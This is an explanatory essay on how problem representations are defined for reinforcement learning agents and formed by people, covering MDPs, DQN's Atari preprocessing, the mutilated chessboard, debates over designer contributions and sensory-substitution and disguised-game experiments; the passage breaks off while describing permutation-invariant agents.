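# How people and machines turn unfamiliar environments into problems they can solve

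## What has to be defined before an agent can learn

A problem representation is the set of objects, possible actions and goal that someone uses to frame a situation as a problem. A person learning an unfamiliar board game has to form one, and a learning program needs one too. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from its environment and chooses how to act on it. An observation is the signal the agent receives at one step, such as a frame of pixels or a line of text. Much of the research on agents belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Traditionally, a human designer has fixed the observations, actions and reward before learning begins.

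### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a set-up is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six parts:

- S, the set of states. A state is a description of the situation that is sufficient to predict what each action will do next.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.
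- R, the reward function, which attaches a number to each move from one state to another.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one.
- ρ₀ (rho), the probability of starting in each state.

The agent receives a state and a reward and picks an action, the environment produces the next state and reward, and the cycle repeats. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes states as the agent's basis for making choices and rewards as the basis for evaluating them. The agent aims to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so knowing the earlier steps would not improve the prediction.

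Abel writes out a small game in full, a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It is four cells wide and three high, with a wall in one cell:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | | +1 |
| 2 | | wall | | −1 |
| 1 | start | | | |

The states are the eleven cells the agent can occupy, which Abel writes as pairs (column, row), so the game starts in (1,1). The actions are ↑, →, ↓ and ←. Each moves the agent one cell in that direction unless the wall or the edge of the grid blocks it, in which case the agent stays put. Entering (4,3) brings a reward of 1, entering (4,2) brings −1, and every other move brings 0. Reaching either of those two cells ends the episode (one run of the game) and returns the agent to the start. The discount factor is 0.99, and it is the only reason for the agent to prefer a shorter route to the +1. The shortest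 route takes five moves, so the reward is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, from the start, while a ten-move route reduces that to about 0.90.

The agent knows the list of cells, the list of actions, and always which cell it is in. It doesn't know T or R. At the start, it also doesn't know that the cells form a grid or that → usually leads to a higher column number. If its first action is ←, it learns that this action left it in (1,1) with a reward of 0.

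Q-learning, a classic method, turns such facts into a policy by means of a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the program updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose α is 0.5 and every entry starts at 0. The first time the agent goes → from (3,3) into the +1 cell, the entry for that move rises to 0.5. On a later run, going → from (2,3) to (3,3) brings no reward, but its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25, because the highest entry for (3,3) is now 0.5. Over many episodes the value of the goal spreads backwards to the start, provided that the agent keeps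 trying actions other than the one with the highest entry. The designer sets the table's rows and columns, and learning changes only the numbers inside it.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

In the grid game the agent observes the full state, but usually an agent observes less than that. A single frame of a tennis video game, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Such cases can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds to the MDP a set Z of possible observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation z after an action has led to a new state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to POMDPs.

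Suppose the designer of the grid game replaces the coordinates with a simpler sensor that detects only whether something blocks the way immediately to the left and to the right. Three cells now produce the same reading (left blocked, right free): (1,1), (1,3) and (3,2). No single move suits all three. In (1,3) the agent should go →, but in (3,2) that move ends the game with −1. Going ↑ is correct in (3,2) but leaves an agent in (1,3) pushing against the top edge forever.

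One remedy is to keep a belief, meaning a probability b(s) for every state, and to revise it after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(z | a, s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

In words, the agent works out where the action would have taken it from each state it might have been in, then weights each result by how well it fits the new reading. (The ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.) For example, an agent might start in one of the three look-alike cells, with probability ⅓ for each, and go ↑. From (1,1) it arrives in (1,2), where both sides are blocked. From (1,3) it does not move, and the reading stays the same. From (3,2) it arrives in (3,3), where both sides are free. These three readings differ, so the agent knows where it is after one safe move. But the calculation uses T and the rule for observations, so an agent that lacks them has to learn them or do without them.

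A cruder remedy is to treat the last few observations together as the state. The most general statement of the problem does not use states at all. *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, defines the environment as a probability for the next observation and reward, given the entire history of observations, rewards and actions. A policy then maps histories to actions. According to the post, this definition covers almost any problem in AI, which is also why nobody can solve it in general. Researchers therefore add restrictions. The most common is to assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant from the history, which makes the problem an MDP.

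### What the designer fixes

The definition leaves open where its parts come from. The transition rule usually belongs to the world, or to whoever wrote the game. The rest is up to the designer, who has to settle at least the following before learning starts:

- which sensors the agent has, and how their signals become numbers;
- how much time passes between one choice and the next;
- which actions it can take, and how coarse they are;
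- what earns reward, and how much;
- when an episode ends.

The designer also has to choose smaller conventions. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) include among these whether the agent or the environment goes first, and point out that treatments of reinforcement learning assume such choices don't matter. They ask whether that is true. If it is, measures of an agent's performance should come out the same whichever conventions the designer picks.

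A fixed function, written φ (phi), often encodes the environment's signals, so that when the environment is in state s, the agent receives φ(s). According to *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), an engineer can use φ to supply high-level features or hide confusing ones, and normally chooses it before learning begins. In practice, the engineer often revises it later. The paper's example is a household robot whose builders adjust its rewards, sensors, and representations of states and actions as they move it between simulation, practice rooms and real homes.

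Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, describes five steps in a reinforcement learning project that involve people. First, they identify a problem that suits reinforcement learning. Second, they formulate the MDP. Third, they choose a learning algorithm and decide whether to build a simulator. People can also help while the agent learns, an optional step that Taylor labels 3′. For example, a pilot can demonstrate flying, and a layperson can say which of two attempts was better. Fourth, they decide whether to deploy the result. Fifth, they maintain it as the system around it or the needs of the business change. The fourth step can lead back to the second, since an agent may collect plenty of reward by doing something nobody wanted, such as riding a bicycle in circles.

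The second step requires balance. An agent with too many actions learns slowly, but one with too few cannot reach the best performance. If the actions are too low-level, the agent has to discover things its designer could have provided, but if they are too high-level, it cannot fine-tune what it does. The reward has to make learning quick while still tracking what people ultimately want. Whether a single number can express every goal is a separate dispute. Taylor is writing about tasks with real consequences and explicitly excludes board games and Atari. Some methods discover useful actions or features automatically, but Taylor judged that they needed much more work before they could help build an MDP that beats an expert's.

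### DQN and the Atari games

The best-known case nonetheless comes from Atari, and it is useful because the system's designers tried to supply so little. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) observes that earlier systems that learned from images or speech had mostly relied on hand-crafted features and did only as well as those features allowed. The paper presents the forerunner of the deep Q-network (DQN), which Google DeepMind published in 2015. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network takes in an image and outputs an estimated value for each action.

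A table listing every possible state of the Atari 2600 would be impossibly large, even though the console is simple. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a platform for testing agents on Atari 2600 games, gives the console's memory as 128 bytes. That is 1,024 bits, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, a number with more than 300 digits. The player sees only the screen, not this memory, and acts through a joystick with three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 18 combinations.

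Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes DQN as receiving the screen, the available actions and the score. Using the same settings throughout, DQN reached a level comparable to a professional games tester's across 49 games. However, the screen and score it received were modified versions of the console's output.

| | The console | What DQN's designers passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 160 × 210 pixels in 128 colours | 84 × 84 pixels in grey, after merging each frame with the one before |
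| Time | 60 frames a second | one choice every four frames, with the last four processed images as input |
| Actions | 18 combinations | those valid in the game at hand, from 4 to 18 |
| Reward | changes in the score, on a different scale in each game | +1 for any gain, −1 for any loss, otherwise 0 |
| End of an episode | game over | during training, the loss of a life |

Each entry addresses a specific problem. The console could not always draw every object in every frame, so some objects flicker. Taking the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames keeps them visible. Shrinking the image and removing the colour reduced the computation. Four images in a row show which way things are moving, the crude remedy for partial observation described earlier. Holding each action for four frames let the agent play about four times as many games with the same computation. In the 2013 version,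 the agent saw only every fourth frame and missed the lasers in Space Invaders because of the rate at which they blink, so the designers switched to every third frame for that game alone.

Reducing every reward to +1 or −1 let the designers use one learning rate for all the games, but it also meant that the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one. The designers gave the network one output per action and deliberately did not indicate which output meant "up".

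Anyone who sets up an Atari game for an agent today chooses from much the same options. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the platform, offers the game as a colour image, a grey image or the 128 bytes of memory, and offers continuous joystick movements as well as the discrete set. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists the same three kinds of observation, with a minimal set of actions as the default. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's general library of environments, by default leaves out actions that have no effect in the game, so the agent doesn't have to learn which controls do nothing. Some choices have changed since 2015. Because the console is deterministic, an agent could in principle do well by memorising one long sequence of button presses. The Farama Foundation therefore recommends "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action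 instead of taking the new one.

### Why the representation matters

The choice of representation can make an enormous difference to the effort a task takes. Konidaris points out in *On the necessity of abstraction* that an agent needs rich senses and controls to be capable of many tasks, yet many tasks are feasible only in the right problem-specific formulation. Abel gives the example of a hiker looking for the way back to a tent, who can track every step and every tree or think in terms of six places, one of which is the bridge over the river.

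In 1946, for example, the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares.

In the obvious representation, which follows the problem's wording, a state is a partly covered board, an action places a domino on two free neighbouring squares, and the goal is a full board. A domino can lie in 108 positions, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to pick 31 of them. A computer checking a billion selections a second would need more than 30 billion years. A program that rejects overlaps as soon as they arise is much faster, but it still has to try every sequence of legal placements before it can report that none fills the board.

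If the squares are coloured as on an ordinary chessboard, the two opposite corners that were removed have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and the covering is impossible.

The state is now just two numbers, the counts of free squares of each colour. It starts at (32, 30), every action subtracts one from both, and the goal is (0, 0). The difference stays at two, so the goal can't be reached. The rules don't depend on colour, and the puzzle would be the same on a blank board, so anyone who solves it this way has added a property that wasn't in the problem statement.

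John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. He stated it in formal logic, without the colours. On that formulation, the number of steps needed by resolution, a standard method of automated proof, grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers can settle the question quickly using other formulations, for example with an algorithm that pairs up neighbouring squares. The colour count also has limits, because it ignores where the squares are. It always gives the right answer when only two squares are removed, because dominoes can always cover the board if one square of each colour is gone. When more squares are removed, the colours can balance even though dominoes cannot cover the board.

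People in an unfamiliar environment work out for themselves what the objects are, what actions they can take and what to aim for, whereas designers have traditionally defined these things for learning agents. Some writers hold that this is what separates human general learning from machine learning.

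## The argument that machines leave this work to people

Writers have defended this claim in several forms for more than thirty years. Set out in numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A learning program optimises within a given definition of the problem.
2. Finding that definition is much of the difficulty.
3. People find it themselves, and find another when the environment changes.
4. Machines receive it from the people who build them.
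5. So human learning and machine learning differ in kind.

Hardly anyone asserts all five claims together. Most of the writers argue that formulating problems is hard and that people do it for machines, and they say less about what follows from this.

### Formulating a problem and solving it

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, complained that AI researchers were doing the hard part of their programs' work. They reduced a scene to a few symbols before the program started, and Brooks thought this was the step that required intelligence. The program was left with mostly search. In one classic exercise, a monkey has to fetch bananas by climbing on a box. Researchers gave the program symbols for boxes, bananas and one thing being above another, which is enough to plan the climb. The same description doesn't help decide whether the bananas are rotten. Which description is useful depends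 on the task, so somebody has to choose it.

Brooks addressed this by building robots that mostly do without such descriptions and link sensing closely to action. His engineers still had to decide which behaviours a robot should have and how those behaviours should interact, so people did much of the work.

In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made a related complaint about computer models of human thought. They criticized BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from data. Kepler had many kinds of data about the planets and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON received the relevant numbers, neatly arranged. In *Salient Sentence Summary*, a digest of their 1992 paper, Harkness reports that they attributed this to hindsight by BACON's creators. They also criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies by matching two descriptions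 statement by statement. People wrote the descriptions, and the critics argued that SME's success depended heavily on how they wrote them. They also rejected the idea that a separate module could supply the descriptions later, because they thought nobody could separate perception from the rest of thought "even in principle".

SME's builders disagreed. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) accepted that building a representation and using it affect each other, but thought researchers could still study the two processes separately. They described PHINEAS, a program that contains SME and had no theory of heat. PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It searched its stored examples for similar behavior and found a case in which flowing liquid evens out two pressures. It then used that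 pattern to create a new process for temperature, in effect heat flow.

PHINEAS added to its own stock of concepts, which is more than Brooks's complaint allows. But the description it received was already about temperature, so it never had to work out that temperature mattered. Almost twenty years later, Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) listed hand-coded representations among the limitations of most work on modelling analogy, including some of their own.

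The best supported step of the argument is that formulating a problem can be the hard part. The domino puzzle is a clear case, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives another: anyone with school algebra can use E = mc², but arriving at the equation took a new way of representing mass and energy. How much of the difficulty lies in the formulation varies from task to task, though. In Roitblat's account of chess, the decisive human step was to represent play as a tree of moves and countermoves. Programs still did not play well until researchers had found better ways of searching the tree and had enough computing power to do it.

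### Crediting the machine with its designers' work

DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, without specialist chess knowledge. Konidaris calls this a major achievement but points out that the program did not have to learn how to represent the board or the moves. Its input was an 8 × 8 array in which each square was empty or held one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and its actions were the legal moves. A robot at a real board would receive camera images and could only drive the motors in its joints. It would have to recognise the same position from any angle, in any lighting and with any style of pieces.

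Konidaris accepts that AlphaZero's formulation is perfectly suitable for a program that only plays chess. But he argues that general AI requires the ability to construct representations, because nobody can give a general-purpose robot a ready-made one for every task it might face, such as playing chess, juggling or booking flights.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turns a similar observation into a rule for measuring machines. He distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations that the system has not met before, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand pictures and writes fixed rules for sorting them. Every picture is new to the program, so a perfect score on those thousand could pass for system-centric generalization. A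 test of developer-aware generalization would have to use pictures that the engineer had not studied.

The difference matters most when developers can see the test. In the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers solve the puzzles in the abstract and write the solution into the program, so the developers are the ones passing the test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of his paper, likewise holds that when a system has special knowledge of a task, its score can reflect its developer's cleverness.

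Roitblat makes the most sweeping version of this charge. He compares the machine to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the end of a marathon and walks across the line. For generative AI, he lists seventeen things that people contribute, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the training task and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the numbers inside the network (its parameters) to reduce its error. He calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt", and thinks a machine must overcome it by creating its own representations and evaluations before it can be generally intelligent.

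One of his cases shows how this can happen. A Bongard problem has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say which feature the drawings on one side share and those on the other lack. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev tackled such problems with deep learning. He first trained a network on a million images built from 24 basic shapes. His system then saw five drawings from each side of a problem and had to pick, from two further drawings, the one that matched the left side. Kharagorgiev himself had turned an open question about what the drawings had in common into a choice between two pictures.

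The list of seventeen is weaker evidence than this case, because its items are of different sorts. The training task and the prompt help to define a problem. The number of layers describes the learner, and people don't choose the layout of their own brains either. "Parameter adjustment" describes how a network changes, much as "changes in the connections between neurons" would for a person, but not what the network can do afterwards. Konidaris notes that a deep network passes its input through many layers and chooses an action based only on the last. He thinks such networks probably succeed at least partly because they learn a new representation along the way. If so, some of the work that Roitblat assigns to people happens during parameter adjustment, the only contribution he assigns to the machine.

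### How far people do it themselves

Konidaris writes that people form task-specific representations effortlessly. This is plausible for recognising a chessboard from an odd angle, but much less plausible for insight problems, which psychologists study because people get stuck on them.

Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an essay adapted from his 2020 book, contrasts these with path problems. A path problem comes with a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and an insight problem, he says, comes with none of them. For example, a drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four. How many socks must someone take out to be certain of a matching pair? Many educated people start calculating with the ratio, which is irrelevant, since any three socks in two colours include a pair. (Saying that the solver starts with nothing is an exaggeration even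 here. The question states the goal, and what the solver lacks is a useful way of describing the situation.)

People can also accept a poor description without noticing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two treatments. Of those told that treatment A would save 200 lives, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 people would die under it. The outcome is the same, and anyone in either group could have restated it the other way, but the gap suggests that many did not.

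People can, however, reformulate a task without help, sometimes with striking results. A keen runner known to psychologists as SF practised repeating random digits until he could manage 81, while most people manage about seven. He used his own method, grouping the digits and treating the groups as race times, dates and other familiar facts. But people often work within whatever formulation they meet first. The argument depends only on people being able to reformulate tasks, not on their doing so reliably, which the evidence does not support.

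### What "differ in kind" could mean

The conclusion could mean at least three things:

- *A limit in principle.* No system that learns by optimising something could ever form its own problem representation.
- *A limit of agents trained on one task.* An agent that learned with one fixed set of observations, actions and rewards cannot replace that set when the task changes.
- *A report on the systems of a given date.* The programs of 1991, 2019 or 2025 relied on people for this work, whatever later ones may do.

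The writers above mostly make claims about machines at a particular time. Chollet wrote in 2019 that arguably even the most advanced systems of the day could not handle a broad category of unforeseen situations, and he proposed a measure to help researchers make progress. Konidaris describes an understudied requirement, then reviews dozens of attempts to meet it. In the 1992 paper, the phrase "even in principle" refers to separating perception from thought. The paper does not rule out machines that form representations, and it presents Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's school that makes analogies between strings of letters, as a step toward them. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that Copycat generates much of its description of a string itself, and that the description depends on which other strings it is comparing.

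Roitblat comes closest to arguing that machines cannot, in principle, do this work. He argues that adjusting parameters cannot solve every type of problem, and he applies this to "foreseeable" models as well as current ones. But he allows that future inventions may make general machine intelligence achievable.

One-task agents are limited partly by logic. Q-learning, for example, never adds a row or a column to its table. More generally, an agent can't learn to respond differently to two situations that always produce the same observations, whatever it does. The same is true of people, who can't sort flowers by their ultraviolet markings with the naked eye. But people can use their hands and eyes to build instruments that overcome this limit.

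This is not enough to show a limit in principle. The weak point is the word "definition" in the first two steps, which can refer either to the interface (the signals that come in, the actions that go out and the standard of success) or to the problem representation the learner comes to use for a particular task. Every learner optimises within some interface, but the hard part, according to the second step, is finding the representation. The two are easy to confuse because designers fixed both at once in AlphaZero and in the grid game, but they can be separated.

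### What evolution and culture supplied

People did not choose their own interface. Natural selection determined what human eyes can detect, how hands move and what hurts long before any individual began to learn. A defender of machines can therefore reply that evolution did for people what designers do for agents.

Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, holds that the inheritance goes well beyond the body. Natural selection can shape a trait only around conditions that recur over many generations, so it cannot prepare a species for problems that are truly new. But problems that differ in their details still share abstract relations, such as similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to vary together. Koenigshofer argues that selection has built implicit knowledge of these relations into the mind, which guides learning and makes new problems solvable. On his view,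 a person who learns to use a strange device had some very general preparation for it.

Satoshi Kanazawa, and separately Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, disagree, describing general intelligence as an adaptation to novelty itself. Koenigshofer considers that contradictory because adaptations evolve in response to recurring conditions, and novel conditions don't recur. His argument is based on the theory of natural selection and doesn't establish how much a person relies on inborn knowledge when learning a particular game.

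Chollet's definitions already account for evolution, with evolutionary history taking the developer's place. In his terms, people today show developer-aware generalization when they handle situations that earlier humans never experienced. Konidaris likewise argues that the representation people use for chess cannot be hard-wired, because nothing remotely like chess appears in our evolutionary past.

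Chess is a poor example of people formulating a problem unaided, because other people designed the game for them. The squares alternate in colour, the pieces fit the hand, and each piece has a name. A beginner normally learns the legal moves and what counts as winning from a teacher or a rule book. These rules are most of what AlphaZero's programmers encoded, although the beginner still has to connect the words to the wooden objects on the table. If a person's "developers" include everyone who invented, taught or wrote down the relevant ideas, people formulate problems unaided much less often than the argument implies.

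People do sometimes work out how to frame a problem without help, since someone has to be the first to think of each idea. In the Roman writer Vitruvius's story, Archimedes could not measure the volume of an irregular crown until he noticed in the bath that his body displaced water. A person who picks up an unexplained game also has nobody to ask, and tests without instructions, such as ARC-AGI-3, are meant to reproduce that situation.

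Evolution and culture therefore give people a starting point, but people and machines still differ when the task changes. People learn a new card game with the senses they already have, whereas an engineer who moves an agent from chess to juggling traditionally changes its observations, actions and reward.

### One interface for every task

A designer could also do the work once and then stay away. Konidaris describes the idea as an "ego-MDP", a single Markov decision process for everything that a general agent does. Its states are what the robot's own sensors can deliver, and its actions are the commands to its motors. Chess and juggling go through the same cameras and joints, and only the reward, and possibly the discount factor, changes with the task. (He concedes that this simplifies matters, because sensors rarely reveal the full state.)

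The agent then needs to turn its flood of signals into a compact description that is sufficient for the task, and to combine small motor commands into larger actions, such as moving a pawn. The encoding φ, which engineers normally fix in advance, is now open to learning:

a = π(φ(o; θ₁); θ₂)

The encoding φ, which has adjustable numbers θ₁, transforms an observation o. The policy π, which has adjustable numbers θ₂, uses the result to pick an action a. Learning changes both sets of numbers to raise the reward. The agent is still optimising within a given definition, as the argument's first step requires, but part of what it finds by optimising is the representation of the task. An agent can do both, so the premises do not establish that machines are limited in principle.

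Robots have done some of this work. Konidaris and his colleagues had a mobile robot learn from its own sensor data what it had to keep track of to use its skills. To open a cupboard, for example, the robot had to be standing in front of it with its arms stowed. Opening the cupboard turned off a learned symbol for "closed" and turned on one for "open". The method starts with a given set of skills, so the robot learned only part of the representation.

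An obvious objection is that a general interface makes a solution possible but doesn't ensure that a machine can find it. Each of a chessboard's 64 squares can be empty or hold one of twelve pieces, so the number of conceivable boards has 72 digits. The number of possible images of the size DQN received, 84 × 84 pixels with 256 shades of grey, has 16,993 digits. Most of those images are noise, but the agent has to discover which differences matter, a task AlphaZero never faced.

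Mathematical results lend the argument some support. Konidaris cites a proof that choosing the best set of higher-level actions is NP-hard even in a very simple version of the problem, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But such results concern perfect solutions in the worst case, and they would apply to brains as much as to computers. People evidently manage with imperfect solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a machine can find good enough representations with a reasonable amount of computation.

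The reward is a different difficulty because in the ego-MDP it varies with the task, and someone has to change it. A robot cannot work out from its cameras alone whether today's task is to win at chess or to tidy the pieces away. The designer could instead send the goal through the interface, for example as an instruction in words, and always reward the agent for carrying it out. The agent would then have to learn to understand the instruction. A person would still supply the goal, but people often get their goals from others too.

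Text could serve as a general interface, but Roitblat regards this as part of the problem. He argues that language models appear to solve many kinds of problem because people worked out how to turn them all into one problem, paraphrasing training text. On his account, a model succeeds if that text contains a suitable pattern and fails otherwise. People did choose this interface for the models, but that matters no more than the fact that people did not choose their own eyes. Nor does an interface have to be tailored to a particular agent. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, which engineers had built for other purposes. Roitblat's further claim that models cannot get beyond the patterns in their training text is a prediction about problems with no published answer, and the results could differ between models.

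Since nothing in principle stops machines from doing this work, only evidence can show how much a given system depends on people, and a high score is not enough. Roitblat stresses that we cannot tell from a correct answer how the system reached it. He describes a hypothetical way to beat the original ARC-AGI puzzles in which a computer generates all the possible grids and people label each with the transformation it could illustrate, so that the model merely reports their decisions. He does not claim that any developer did this. Chollet's precaution is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen.

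Even then, people may help by how they present the task. In 2024 Goh and colleagues compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use a language model. Roitblat notes that when the model worked alone, it was given a prompt the researchers had refined over many attempts, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes. He attributes the difference in results to the prompt. He may be right, but to find out, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only what people contribute.

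## Making sense of unfamiliar signals and controls

Experimenters can find out how much a learner depends on familiar signals by changing the signals and keeping the task the same. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1960s, and computer scientists more recently with learning agents. Similar experiments change the controls instead.

### Touch in place of sight

*Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969) describes a device that turns a camera picture into touch. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built it as a practical aid for blind people and a way to study how the nervous system handles incoming signals. The user sat in a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, arranged in a 20 × 20 grid, and steered a television camera on a tripod. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright.

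A year later, in *Seeing with the skin*, White, Saunders and colleagues reported tests with 30 blind people and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. When the camera stayed still and nobody corrected their answers, users could hardly tell a circle from a square or a triangle after 60 attempts. With corrections, they reached 60 percent accuracy after 54 attempts. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they identified every shape correctly by the third set of 18 attempts, in a second or less. A new household object often needed up to 15 minutes of exploration, but by its fifth appearance users could often name it within ten seconds. Later objects took less time than earlier ones.

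When people moved the camera, they described objects in front of them rather than the sensations on their backs that they reported when it was still. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever enlarged the image. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a signal to a stable outside world when it shifts exactly in step with their own movements.

Researchers disagree about how much such devices achieve. Bach-y-Rita, in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, wrote that blind users could catch a ball rolling across a table. A 2023 review, *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, concludes from his work that people can interpret information from the skin as readily as from the eyes, though at lower resolution. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, consider such claims too strong. Users are slower and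 less accurate than people relying on sight or ordinary touch, and at the time no study had shown that users could follow several objects at once. White and colleagues had blamed the coarse display, but Deroy and Auvray doubt that better hardware would close the gap. They compare using the device to reading, in which a person learns a code for meanings they already know.

Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, is more sceptical. In a clinical trial of the BrainPort, which stimulates the tongue, most blind users did not reach the pass mark of six out of ten words, although they had trained on those words repeatedly. Peli argues that even a pass would have shown little, because the ten words differed in length and outline. He and his colleagues gave sighted people images that preserved only those two clues. Training on ten words raised scores on those words from 13.5 to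 82 percent, but scores on 50 other words presented the same way rose only from 14 to 24.1 percent. The participants had learned to tell ten shapes apart rather than to read.

Few blind people have adopted sensory substitution devices. Cost and bulk were once plausible reasons, but *A self-training program for sensory substitution devices* points out that smartphones have largely solved both problems. *iReach*, which presents a simpler aid for blind infants, attributes the low adoption to the large amount of tactile or acoustic signal that users have to process.

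People can evidently learn to recognize objects from an unfamiliar signal within hours if they can move the sensor and someone corrects them. The engineers made the task easier, though, because the grid on the back kept the layout of the picture. A device that scattered the same 400 signals at random would have been a much harder test, and none of the participants were given one.

### A video game in disguise

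In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew the graphics of a video game to take away players' priors, the assumptions that a learner brings to a new environment. In the game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink slime creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players knew only that they should finish quickly and that the arrow keys were the controls. A new group of 120 people played each version, and the shortest route was the same in all of them.

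| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
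| Ladders that need the up key, then right and left in turn | 3.6 | 6 |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than in the original |
| All the visual disguises at once | 20 | 40 |

Players worked out what to do, and in which order, by recognising the objects. Nearly everyone in the original game fetched the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both looked like plain blocks.

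Two of the versions add a second disguise to an earlier version, so each is best compared with the version it builds on. Hiding the objects' meaning added 2.5 minutes to players' time, and decoys that concealed the objects' locations added another 3.4. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes to the time for the version with filled-in space. Very general assumptions, such as that a distinct object is worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike, therefore seem to matter at least as much as knowing what a key is for. The 20-minute figure for the full disguise is probably too low, because players had at most half an hour and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

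The game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so the team gave an agent a smaller one. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 with disguised graphics. The agent, which received extra reward for finding surprising things, took about 4 million either way. Further disguises of meanings, objects and usable surfaces made no significant difference to it. It did need nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues put this down to its convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image and so treats similar patches alike. The designers had built one human prior into the agent through the shape of its network. (The averages cover only training runs that succeeded.)

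Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game. Rewards were hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Sensors in an unknown order

DQN learned from nearly raw pixels, so it did not need hand-crafted features, but every weight in an ordinary network is still tied to a fixed position in the input. If someone swaps two input signals, the network multiplies each one by the weight meant for the other and cannot detect the swap.

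Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, designed agents that tolerate this. They put an extra layer in front of the network that chooses actions, and it works as follows:

1. The layer splits the observation into parts, each a single number or a patch of 6 × 6 pixels, and passes each part to its own copy of one small network.
2. Each copy sees only its own part and the agent's previous action. It produces a key, which reflects what sort of signal this appears to be, and a value, which carries the content.
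3. An attention mechanism compares the keys with a fixed set of queries to get a weight for each part, and adds up the weighted values.
4. The network behind the layer receives the totals and picks an action.

The order of the parts doesn't affect the total because a sum is the same in any order. Suppose three sensors have weights 2, 0 and 1 and values 5, 3 and 4. The total is 2·5 + 0·3 + 1·4 = 14. If the sensors are shuffled, each value keeps its weight, so the total is still 14.

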